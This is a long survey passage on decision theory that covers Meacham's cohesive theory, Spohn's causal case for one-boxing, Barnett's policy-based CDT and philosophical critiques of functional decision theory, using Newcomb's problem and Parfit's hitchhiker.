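Fisher presents his theory as a rival to CDT, which he describes as the most widely accepted decision theory. He concedes that intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer either, but argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. If a theory of dispositions can serve those purposes, there seems little reason not to call it a decision theory. A causal theorist would have to reply that the purposes include advising the driver at the cash machine, where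 a fact about his upbringing may seem irrelevant.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) reaches a similar kind of theory from a problem that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, an outcome worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. Under both CDT and EDT she therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

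If Eve could bind herself in advance, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, concluded that her theory is not at fault and that she is simply unlucky that she can't bind herself. Meacham rejects this defence because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. He adds that it doesn't help Eve that her theory would have served her well in another situation, particularly as other rules would serve her well in this one.

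The rule he offers as an example is cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs, her desires and the acts open to her. She evaluates each strategy S by the probabilities and utilities that she had at the start:

CoEU(S) = Σ P₀(o : S) × U₀(o)

The colon stands for "if", and Meacham leaves open whether to read it evidentially or causally. P₀ could be her first beliefs, but he prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to the problem she faces. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she could have.

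By this rule the driver pays, even if he was unconscious when the stranger found him. Meacham emphasizes that, unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, the rule doesn't require an agent to have willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment. He describes cohesive theories as "simply rules which prescribe acts to agents in decision problems". This describes a decision theory as well as any other definition does, and it fits a theory that evaluates strategies first and evaluates acts only through them.

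Cohesive decision theory closely resembles Dai's UDT, but it does not refer to algorithms or mathematical functions. This difference matters for the causal version of the theory. Meacham notes that a CDT agent who can bind herself will still take both boxes if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, because no binding could have affected it. The causal version of his own theory also recommends two-boxing in this case. The evidential version recommends one-boxing, as TDT does, but for a different reason. Meacham also sketches a global version that selects a strategy for every possible agent at once, so that different people's acts fit together as one person's acts at different times do. Under TDT, an agent coordinates only with processes whose behaviour depends on the same computation as hers.

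Some readers asked Meacham why an agent should act on her initial beliefs when she now knows more. He answered that the strategy responds to what she has learned. Demski later gave a similar answer to MacAskill's sandwich example. Meacham concedes that his theory has odd results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so on Meacham's theory she should go, even though she expects to drink once she is there. This problem affects any theory that selects the best plan regardless of whether the agent will keep to it.

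### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since the 1970s, but came to think that the usual explanation of why two-boxers are poor, that the predictor rewards irrationality, sounded "self-pitying". His new position depends on distinguishing an act from the decision to perform it, which is an earlier event with its own effects.

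He explains the idea with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the prize does not depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, because the prize will already have been decided. If she can foresee this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention.

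In Spohn's account, she should make her decision before midnight. The decision causes both the scanner's reading and, the next day, her act. Deciding to drink therefore brings her $10,000 and a few bad hours, while deciding not to brings her neither. CDT recommends the decision with the better effects, so she decides to drink. At noon she drinks without further thought. By Spohn's definition, someone who is still open to reconsidering has not yet decided.

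Most causal graphs used in decision theory show the act but not the decision. Removing the decision from Spohn's graph requires an arrow that runs backwards in time, from the drinking to the scanner's reading. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". It represents the omitted common cause, the decision, rather than backward causation. He draws no such arrow in the smoking lesion case, because the lesion causes the desire to smoke and the decision does not cause the lesion. He therefore agrees with other causal theorists that the agent should smoke.

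Parfit's hitchhiker is much like the toxin puzzle, with the stranger in place of the scanner. The driver's decision in the desert to pay causes the stranger to believe him and later causes the driver to pay. It saves his life at a cost of $1,000, so he should make it. Once he reaches the city, he simply carries it out.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because the agent may hear about it only when the boxes are in front of her. Eells, who developed the tickle defence, assumed that some unknown earlier factor caused both the prediction and the agent's decision, and concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. On his account, a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she thinks about it, just as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering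 the question. Spohn admits that this claim may be the weak part of his account.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves to one-boxing before they know whether they will ever face the problem. He doubts that this is wise, and imagines a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only after finding that the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Anyone who faces the demon's boxes should take both, which gives $1,000 to someone who has bound herself to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 to a committed two-boxer. An agent who has no idea which problem she is more likely to meet therefore has no reason to bind herself either way. A reader replied that in ordinary life people often reward others for being trustworthy and seldom punish them for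 it.

It is debatable whether Spohn has stayed within CDT, as he says he has. In comments on the LessWrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, one reader hoped this would not be "a case of changing CDT and calling the result CDT". After reading eight pages of the paper, the reader thought the causal label was reasonable. All the arrows in Spohn's full graph are ordinary causal ones, and in the toxin puzzle he seems right to keep the label. But his result depends on people being able to settle a question in advance. If the driver reopens the question at the cash machine, he faces a new decision, and by causal reasoning he should keep the money. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn acknowledges how much he owes to resolute choice, which he hopes to bring under his own theory. A TDT agent doesn't need such resolve, since she would reach the same conclusion if she reconsidered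 at the cash machine.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit replied to Gauthier that the driver should become trustworthy if he can, but that it would still be irrational for him to pay. He supported this with the more extreme case of the armed robbery. After taking the drug, the man tells the robber: "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." It is hard to believe that saying this is rational, even if taking the drug was.

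Barnett accepts the consequence that Parfit thought absurd. The man's behaviour is part of the course of action with the best result, so Barnett counts it as rational. He thinks it seems irrational because of what happens after the robber leaves. The robber kills people who might report his car's number to the police, and without the drug the man would have every reason to report it. Taking the drug is the only way to assure the robber that he won't. Barnett adds that if the man survived without taking the drug, he should still not report the number, because keeping quiet was part of the best plan. Barnett's position is consistent, but most people would probably find it harder to accept than the claim that the driver should pay.

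The robbery is a weaker objection to some of the other theories, because the drug takes away the man's ability to reason, whereas the driver at the cash machine is clear-headed and remembers why he promised to pay. McClennen can therefore say that the driver exercises reason in carrying out his plan, while the drugged man does not exercise reason in raving. Spohn can agree with Parfit about the drug, since Spohn thinks the driver's only decision is the one he makes in the desert, which CDT already counts as rational. To show that paying is irrational, Parfit has to rely on the fact that the driver is now safe and would be better off keeping his money. His opponents accept this fact but think other things matter too.

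Parfit's position, like MacAskill's global CDT, also shows that standard theories have always covered more than acts in the narrow sense. Acquiring a disposition is something a person can do, so CDT can rank the driver's possible dispositions by their effects.

### Choosing a policy without impossible suppositions

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an agent to suppose that a function returns a value it doesn't return, when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the act in question. That supposition may be false, but it could have been true, because there could be agents of that kind.

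Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory develops a similar idea. The agent does not ask what would happen if her decision function gave a different answer. She asks what would happen if she had a different decision function. Barnett adds a physical variable, POLICY, to the causal graph, with arrows to her act and to any prediction or copy of her. Let πₐ be the property of being an agent who does a in her present decision problem. The expected utility of a is then:

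EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(POLICY = πₐ)) × U(o)

The formula ranks acts, and all the arrows in its graph are causal. In Newcomb's problem, the graph is the same as in CDT, but the intervention is on the policy rather than the act. Since the policy influences the prediction, the agent takes one box.

Barnett proposes locating the policy in the earliest physical thing that faithfully represents the agent's decision procedure, which for an AI system would be its original source code. What each agent should do can therefore depend on the history of the case. Suppose a professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both machines, so if they meet in a prisoner's dilemma, each should cooperate. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent", and the students independently come up with the same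 algorithm, neither machine's policy influences the other, so each should defect. Under FDT, they should cooperate in both cases because they compute the same function.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's policy influences whether the stranger helps him. When Barnett's agent works out which policy is best, she ignores anything she has observed since her policy came into being. The driver therefore pays, because he still counts the risk of dying in the desert even though he can see that he is in the city. By the same reasoning, an agent should pay Nesov's counterfactual mugger after the coin has landed tails. Barnett admits that he knows of no compelling argument for paying in that case. He defends ignoring these observations mainly because it lets people like the driver make promises that others can believe.

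However, Barnett does not want his agent to act as if she had always followed the best plan. Suppose a gym membership is worth $550 to her and costs $600, or $500 if she registered last year. The best plan was to register and then join, which would have left her $50 better off. But she can't remember whether she registered, and thinks the probability that she did is p. The expected value of joining now is p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50, so she should join only if p is at least one half. Barnett gets this result by letting her policy cover only her current choice and treating last year's registration as a separate fact. He rejects, as a general principle, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational to behave as though one had committed to it.

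Policy-based CDT avoids impossible mathematics by having the agent imagine that her past was different, but the driver cannot now alter the policy he brought into the desert. Barnett replies that when someone chooses an act, she also chooses to have been the kind of agent who does it. Joyce would say that she can only *wish* to have been that kind of agent, and that the options such an agent would have had are not open to her. It is also unclear where the policy ends and its causes begin. If the smoking lesion were part of the policy, the agent would suppose that she controls it and would refrain from smoking. Barnett excludes the lesion, but worries that there may be no principled general way to separate a policy from its causes.

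Even so, policy-based CDT helps to separate two objections raised in the dispute about the name, that FDT relies on impossible suppositions and that it evaluates the wrong kind of thing. An agent who follows policy-based CDT chooses acts by their place in a policy, ignores some of what she has seen and takes one box. She does this without supposing anything impossible, so only the second objection could apply to her theory.

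### Where to intervene

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has proposed a classification that brings these theories together. He sorts Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that correlates acts with states. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, for example, have the same payoffs with the sums used here but different causal structures. He sorts decision theories by their "points of intervention", the places in the causal structure where the agent imagines making a change and then traces its effects.

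The hitchhiker case has several such places. The driver's upbringing gave him dispositions that influenced his decision in the desert, and that decision influenced both the stranger and what the driver does at the cash machine. The table shows where each theory would have him intervene.

| | Point of intervention | Does the driver pay? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | His act at the cash machine | No |
| McClennen | The plan he adopts in the desert | Yes, if he adopted one |
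| Spohn | His decision in the desert | Yes, if he settled the matter there |
| Gauthier (1986) | The disposition he brings to the bargain | Yes |
| Fisher | His disposition at the critical point | Yes, if that point comes before he meets the stranger |
| Meacham | His strategy for every problem, judged by his initial beliefs | Yes |
| Barnett | The earliest physical form of his policy | Yes |
| TDT | The output of his computation | Yes |

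TDT fits this scheme, but it intervenes on the output of a computation rather than on a plan, decision or disposition. Those exist at particular times, and people could have had different ones. A computation's output does not exist at a particular time, and Easwaran notes that if an agent is a deterministic algorithm, it is in some sense logically impossible to intervene on its output. Intervening on the output lets a TDT agent cooperate with a twin who shares no causal history with her, but it also requires an account of intervention that the other theories do not need.

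Easwaran also considers a pluralist view, on which more than one point of intervention may be relevant to rationality, and these may give conflicting answers. The driver's best act would then be to keep his money, while his best character would be one that leads him to pay, and no further standard would decide between them. Whether he kept the money or paid, he would be rational in one respect and irrational in another. Under global CDT, by contrast, the driver's question at the cash machine is about an act, and the answer is the one CDT gives, to keep the money.

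Pluralism explains why intelligent people have disagreed about these cases for so long, but the driver still has to choose what to do. Demski's argument that one agent's decisions should fit together would also count against leaving the conflict unresolved. If the pluralist is right, "decision theory" refers to a family of theories that differ over where to intervene, and TDT is an unusual member of it.

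### Schwarz's dilemma

In his referee's report on FDT, Schwarz questioned whether it is really an alternative to CDT. On one common formulation of CDT, the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent did it. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if they accept this formulation and disagree only about what would happen. Schwarz argued that, if so, FDT is a special case of CDT, and that Gibbard and Harper, Joyce and other leading causal theorists would agree with its rule for evaluating acts. "Causal" might then be a poor name for the rule, since Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that conditionals about what would happen if the agent did something follow causal dependence.

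On this reading, FDT is certainly a decision theory, but it relies on implausible claims about what would happen. The driver at the cash machine would have to accept that if he kept his money now, he would probably be dead in the desert. Schwarz allows that people sometimes use such conditionals to reason back from an act to what must have led to it, especially if the predictor is extremely reliable. But the conditional can still be read in the ordinary way, on which the driver would be alive and $1,000 richer, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show why that reading is the wrong one for making decisions.

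Schwarz preferred the alternative, on which FDT is about what would happen if FDT *recommended* an act. But that does not fit the common formulation of CDT. As in the blackmail case, the driver would evaluate keeping the money largely by situations in which he doesn't keep it, since a stranger who expects him to keep it usually leaves him in the desert.

Meacham's and Barnett's theories also assess acts in this strange way. Under either theory, the driver evaluates a policy of keeping the money, and under that policy he usually dies in the desert. If this feature disqualified FDT as a decision theory, it would disqualify theirs too. When Schwarz discusses binding, he criticizes the advice of FDT and of Fisher's and Meacham's proposals, but he still calls them "a family of non-standard decision theories".

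## The objection that it is a sketch and not yet a theory

Schwarz can call FDT a non-standard decision theory only if it is definite enough to count as a theory, and some philosophers doubt that it is. *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018) is an interview with Greaves, a causal decision theorist who then directed the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. When Wiblin asked her whether any theories besides CDT and EDT had merit, she named two, by Ralph Wedgwood and Frank Arntzenius. She was less sure about TDT, UDT and FDT because, she said, nobody had written about them as precisely and rigorously as people write about CDT and EDT. She could not tell whether they offered a genuine competitor or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

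Other critics have since made the objection more specific. They argue that FDT needs an account of what would follow if a function returned a value it does not return, and an account of when two physical processes compute the same function.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

An FDT agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem still has to evaluate taking both, by supposing that her decision function returns "both boxes". This supposition is necessarily false, like 2 + 2 = 5, and philosophers call it a counterpossible supposition.

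For example, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and assume that anyone who works through the function's rules can prove that it returns 1. If the agent then supposes that it returns 2, it follows that 1 = 2, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1. Multiplying each side by 1,000,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box holds as much as a full one. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 and also $1,001,000, and she can make it worth any sum by multiplying by other numbers. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, which logicians call explosion.

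*Contaminated Worlds Theory* applies similar reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a sum, 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. If we suppose that the two sides are literally unequal, subtracting 1,048 from each makes 6,288 unequal to itself. Subtracting 6,288 then makes 0 unequal to itself, and adding any number to both sides makes that number unequal to itself too. If the supposition instead means that addition is a slightly different operation, it might avoid the contradiction, but it would no longer be about addition. The essay grants that logicians can model impossible suppositions, but objects that FDT does not specify what else changes when an agent makes one.

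In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the problem using proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who wants to show that there is no largest prime supposes that there is one and accepts everything that follows, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent supposes things in the same way, she must accept that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square. MacAskill instead tries to picture the closest world in which the sum comes out differently. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he ends up picturing a world without atoms or electrons. Nothing has any value in that world, so picturing it doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

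Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still make sense. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she couldn't calculate anything if she were unsure whether 0 = 1. The axioms imply that her function returns "one box", and whatever follows from a certainty has a probability of 1, so she has to give "one box" a probability of 1. But she is supposing that the function returns "both boxes", so she has to give that a probability of 1 as well, although the function cannot return both. It is unclear what an average weighted by these probabilities would mean.

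He also worries that suppositions of this kind aren't limited to a particular time or place. Someone who asks what would have happened if she had missed this morning's train can imagine the world unchanged until just before the train left, and then work forwards. A supposition about what FDT recommends covers every occasion on which anyone uses it, so there is no obvious place to start. It is also unclear whether supposing that FDT gives certain advice on one problem changes its advice on others. If supposing that FDT recommended a sandwich over soup also meant supposing that it recommended taking both of Newcomb's boxes, an FDT agent who prefers sandwiches would have to eat soup to get the million.

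### The dispute over Joyce's theorem

These doubts also affect Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to Joyce's theorem, which they think covers FDT as well as CDT. Representation theorems like Joyce's derive expected utility theory from simpler constraints on preference and belief, which gives decision theorists something to rely on besides intuitions about strange cases.

Schwarz objects that the theorem requires an agent's probabilities to stay coherent when she supposes an act. FDT seems to violate this requirement whenever she supposes something impossible. In the blackmail case, it also violates the requirement that she does the act in the situations she is supposing. Schwarz does not insist that every theory needs a representation theorem, but he would like to know which of CDT's constraints on preference Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

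Their formula avoids part of this criticism. It applies Pearl's intervention to a graph in which some nodes stand for the outputs of functions. An intervention always yields coherent probabilities for the nodes, because the graph leaves out the mathematics that would make the probabilities conflict, including any axioms from which the agent could derive that 1 = 2. The graph treats "one box" and "both boxes" as two values a node might take, like heads and tails. The blackmail case remains a problem because the agent still evaluates refusing mostly by situations in which she does not refuse.

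Using a graph also means someone has to supply one. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any mathematical statement and works out what things would be like if it were true. They admit they do not know how to define it, so they assume the agent already has a graph of what depends on what. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a similar method for subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. This is why MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note.

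Demski replied that CDT also starts by relying on an account it has yet to supply, and he questioned whether causal structure is always easier to learn. He imagined a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Since the simulation always makes the same move, the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls both players than to discover that they run on separate computers. A causal theorist would say that the robot had mistaken a correlation for control. The example shows how a learner might arrive at FDT's graph, but not that the graph is right.

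Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent only has to judge how a prediction would differ if her function returned something else, not reason about impossible mathematics in general, and people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who has not worked out what she will do, because she too lacks a proof. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an agent clever enough to follow the argument for one-boxing will be almost certain that she one-boxes. To consider two-boxing, she then has to suppose the opposite of something she has nearly proved.

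Researchers have made more progress on uncertainty about mathematics than on false suppositions. Demski cites logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It lets an agent be certain of some axioms without being certain of everything that follows from them, which partly answers Schwarz's point about coherence. But so far it has given Demski only an evidential way of supposing that an agent's function returns a particular output, which leads to FDT's advice in some problems but not in general. In the discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, someone sympathetic to these theories conceded that it is "pretty unclear" what metaphysics could make sense of supposing false mathematics. Giving weight to worlds that one's observations rule out is easier to understand, because it fits the view that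 all possible worlds are real.

Schwarz proposes that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which avoids the impossibility. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares rule out his proposal by assuming that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and remains certain whatever she supposes. She can then imagine choosing differently only by imagining that FDT gives different advice. Schwarz found no explanation for this assumption. One reason to keep the assumption is that his proposal makes cooperation with a twin harder to justify. If the agent supposes only that she is a different kind of person, nothing follows about a twin who came into existence independently. Barnett accepts this result in his own theory.

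### When two processes run the same algorithm

Under FDT, an agent's choice bears on what her twin does because they both compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If someone enters 2 + 3, it displays −5. The machine computes the negative of the sum if the sign has its usual meaning, but it computes the sum if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that there are just two machines and different ways of reading them. By the same reasoning, whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm depends on how one reads the simulation, and so does FDT's advice about Newcomb's problem.

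One of MacAskill's readers answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that the states of one can stand for the states of the other throughout the calculation. If a simulation of the agent prints "deux boîtes" where she would say "two boxes", she can pair the two outputs and consider them together. Her brain and the simulation also differ in speed and power use, but these differences do not matter to the problem. This seems a good answer for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the box in response to only one of the simulation's two outputs. That makes it easy to tell which output corresponds to one-boxing, whatever the simulation prints.

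MacAskill also worries that such matches are too easy to find. On most accounts of computation, a process computes a function if some mapping connects its physical states to the steps of the computation. If the mapping can be chosen freely enough, many processes will compute many functions at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an agent who supposed a different output would also have to suppose a different economy. The effects on the economy could then outweigh the contents of the boxes in the agent's decision.

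The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed limits on these mappings, in reply to Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. One can easily pair the states a rock passes through in an hour with the steps of one run of a program, but Chalmers requires the pairing to hold also for what the object would have done from other starting states and with other inputs. For a complex computation, the object must also have separate parts that affect one another as the computation specifies. A rock does not meet these conditions, and an economy is very unlikely to meet them for FDT's algorithm. A good simulation of the agent might well meet them, since it would respond to other problems as she would.

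Chalmers's account reduces MacAskill's problem but does not remove it. Chalmers accepts that one system can run several computations, and the foreign calculator seems to meet his conditions on both readings. His account also depends on a process's internal organization, which can differ between two processes that always give the same answers. For example, a predictor might work out the agent's choice in fewer steps than the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to cover such a predictor, since they compare the predictor and the agent to calculators of different designs.

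Bentham's Bulldog thinks hardly any real predictor would run the agent's exact algorithm. FDT must therefore determine whether the predictor's algorithm would give a different output if the agent's did. The same question arises about the agent and her brother, or about two successive versions of an AI model. The blogger sees no way to answer it, because it is about how one mathematical function would differ if another were different, which it could not be.

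Even exact similarity causes a puzzle when it depends on what the agent chooses. Suppose another prisoner has been psychologically identical to the agent until now, and he defects. The blogger asks what the agent has most reason to do, whether or not she knows that he defects. If she defects too, they are running the same algorithm, so it seems she should cooperate. But if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. A defender of FDT could answer that two deterministic reasoners in the same state, with the same evidence, cannot choose differently, so the second case never arises. If chance can make them choose differently, the agent should treat the other prisoner as an imperfect twin.

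### Predictors who do not study the agent's reasoning

MacAskill next considers predictors who don't compute anything like the agent's decision function. One knows only whether people are Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Another has painted a box the agent's favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to leave it behind. A predictor needs to do only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like these. An FDT agent would treat such predictions as mere correlations and take both boxes. But he says the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

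Several readers thought that taking both boxes was the right answer to the nationality case. An English agent knows she is English, so if the predictor never fills boxes for the English, hers is empty whatever she does, and she should take both boxes even under EDT. The theories disagree only if the predictor uses a trait that the agent cannot detect in herself. Suppose that half of all people have such a trait, and that 70% of those with it take one box, compared with 30% of those without it. The predictor fills the box for everyone with the trait. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000, and taking both is worth 0.3 × $1,001,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $301,000. Under FDT and CDT, taking both is better by $1,000. This case resembles the smoking lesion at least as much as it resembles the usual Newcomb problem, so someone who would smoke in the lesion case and take one box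 in Newcomb's may have no firm view about it.

Demski was willing to let FDT recommend both boxes when the predictor's method is this crude. But he also suggested that nationality might be more than a mere correlation. Perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and take both boxes partly because of it. If one of them supposes that her reasoning leads to one box, she may have to suppose the same about the rest of that tenth. This would matter only if it changed the prediction. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, raising the share of one-boxers from 45% to 55% would fill her box, but raising it from 30% to 40% would not. The suggestion is ingenious, but it illustrates the critics' complaint, because nobody can say whether the fairy tale should count without an account of whose reasoning depends on whose.

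MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line where there is none. He starts with a physical process, like the lesion, that makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the box. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, sees that it will lead the agent to take one box, and fills the box for that reason. FDT's supporters would presumably now want the agent to take one box. MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that a person is involved, especially if that person barely understands what she is doing. One could also make the physical process gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

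Demski and another reader replied that any theory of maximizing will produce such switches. Someone who wants the cheaper of two hotels will switch when the price of one falls a penny below the other's. But the hotels are equally good when their prices cross, so the switch makes little difference to her. In MacAskill's series, by contrast, a small change could take the agent from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000, if sharing an algorithm is all or nothing.

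The reply works better if the agent can be unsure whether the prediction depends on her output. Let r be her probability that it does. As with the imperfect twin, she should switch when r reaches 0.001, where the two choices are equally good. As the process comes to resemble a predictor, r can rise smoothly, and FDT's jump is then no worse than the hotel guest's. But to give r a value, she has to know what it would mean for the prediction to depend on her output, and MacAskill says FDT has not explained this.

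### Using conditional probabilities instead

Ordinary conditional probabilities would seem to fill both gaps. The agent could ask how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returned "one box", and how much if she learned that it returned "both boxes". While undecided, she can ask this without supposing anything she knows to be impossible. She also needs no account of when two algorithms are the same, because every correlation counts. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this repair turns FDT into updateless EDT, in which an agent follows the policy that, before observing anything, she would have been gladdest to learn she had.

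The blogger's example is a gene that is correlated with taking both boxes. The predictor looks for the gene and ignores how the agent reasons. If the agent learned that her algorithm returned "one box", she would become confident that she lacked the gene and would be rich, so under the repaired theory she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, learning that her algorithm returned "smoke" would be evidence that she had the arterial lesion, so she doesn't smoke. FDT's supporters reject EDT largely because EDT gives answers like these.

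One might modify the repair so that she considers only what her output reveals about other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so she could smoke. But suppose an algorithm checks people for the lesion and, on finding it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Refraining would be good evidence that the algorithm had not found the lesion, so she would refrain again. The blogger concludes that FDT needs a measure of how much one algorithm's output depends on another's. The measure would have to ignore irrelevant similarities between the algorithms, such as making the same jokes, and could not simply be the correlation between their decisions. The blogger doubts that such a measure exists.

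The same repair would preserve even less of TDT. A TDT agent updates on what she has seen, and learning her computation's output gives her almost the same information as learning what she will do. If she conditioned on that output instead of intervening on it, she would in effect be following ordinary EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version. They did not adopt one, because they had no definition of a probability conditional on a false mathematical statement. EDT has a similar difficulty with an act the agent is certain she will not do.

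Some researchers would not mind the collapse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes updateless EDT as "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", because the two seem to disagree only about problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. An agent who follows updateless EDT takes one box, cooperates with her twin and pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. Someone who adopted FDT for these results would lose little by switching. Yudkowsky, however, wanted a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking, and updateless EDT recommends both only if something like the tickle defence succeeds.

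### What the formal versions take as given

As Demski told MacAskill, FDT is a deliberately loose umbrella term, so a fairer test of rigor might be to examine the exact theories it covers. UDT is exact for one-player game trees, such as the one for the transparent Newcomb problem. But that tree gives the agent the predictor imagines and the agent in front of the boxes the same information state. Someone who shared MacAskill's doubts about the calculators might draw a tree with two information states, and the best policy would then have the imagined agent take one box and the real agent take both. The tree therefore yields a choice only after someone has decided which agents count as the same.

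Demski also cites modal UDT, in which the agent is a fixed program that will do only one thing. The theory uses provability logic to define which outcomes count as possible, so the program can compare several options by what it can prove. Given an exact mathematical description of the agent and its problem, the theory derives what would follow from each option. This is some evidence that reasoning about one's own output need not lead to logical explosion. Demski regards modal UDT as a toy model, and he finds it slightly awkward to call it a version of FDT because it has no graph. He also says that such toy theories take both boxes more often than he would like.

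*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* covers more theories at once. It gives each variable in a causal graph a second node, called its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her decision rule to her act, and another connects the rule to how the predictor makes predictions. In the table, D is the act, R is the decision rule, O is what the agent has observed and U is her utility.

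| | Expected utility | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given D, O) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(D), O), physical graph | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | E(U given do(D), O), logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U given R) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
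| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(R)), physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E(U given do(R)), logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

These verdicts follow from the graphs by calculation. When the boxes are transparent, for example, O includes what is in them, so an agent who conditions on O treats the million as settled. In the twin dilemma, the verdicts of the causal and functional theories depend on which kind of graph the agent uses. The twins have the same source code, which a computer translates into a working policy for each. Changing how the code works for one twin changes it for both in the logical graph, but only for that twin in the physical graph.

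The paper assumes the arrows in the logical graph rather than deriving them. It acknowledges that FDT has "an epistemic problem". One could get the information EDT needs by watching similar agents face the same decision. An experimenter could get the information CDT needs by assigning acts to those agents at random, and the information updateless CDT needs by assigning them decision rules. But no experimenter can assign a different output to a mathematical function, and nobody has explained, even in principle, how an FDT agent could discover what would follow from a different output.

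The agent in the third row is the closest to TDT, but she takes both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky says a TDT agent pays in Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) helps explain the discrepancy. Under CDT, everything downstream of an agent's act lies in the future, so she cannot have observed it yet, but in a graph of logical dependence she can. The hitchhiker sees that he is in the city, although his rescue is downstream of whether his algorithm pays. When he sets the node for his algorithm's output, he has to either keep this observation or forget it. If he keeps it, paying only costs him money, but if he forgets it, he counts the rescue in favour of paying, so he pays. The general idea of choosing an algorithm's output does not settle which he should do.

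He also has to decide whether to delete the arrows leading into the node, as Pearl does. In the essay's example, someone has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. In both versions, she forgets what is downstream of her decision. If she also deletes the incoming arrows, burning the money is no longer evidence that she will live, so she keeps it. If she leaves the arrows in place, burning it is still evidence that she will live, so she burns it. The essay's author is unsure which version is better.

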